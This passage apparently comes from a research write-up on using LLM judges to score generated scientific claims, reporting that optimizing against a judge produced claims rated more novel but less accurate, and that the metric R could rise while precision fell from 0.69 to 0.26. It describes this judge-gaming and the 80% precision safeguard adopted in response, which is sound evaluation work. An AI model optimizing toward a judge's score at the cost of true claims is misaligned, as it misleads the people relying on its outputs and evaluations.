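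A second judge, GPT, also rated the new claims as more novel but lower in quality. These results come from one procedure and one optimizer run, so they show that optimizing for a judge can do this much damage, but they don't establish whether it usually does.

*R* would not always have revealed the problem. For GPT on NAS-Bench-201, *R* rose by 1.04 while precision fell from 0.69 to 0.26. False claims lower *R* only slightly if the panel also doubted them. Ten claims that the panel rates at 0.10 have an *R* of 1.0 if just two are true, while ten rated at 0.90 have an *R* of zero even if nine are true. Yang and Shi therefore count a higher *R* as an improvement only if precision is at least 80% of its value in the comparison.
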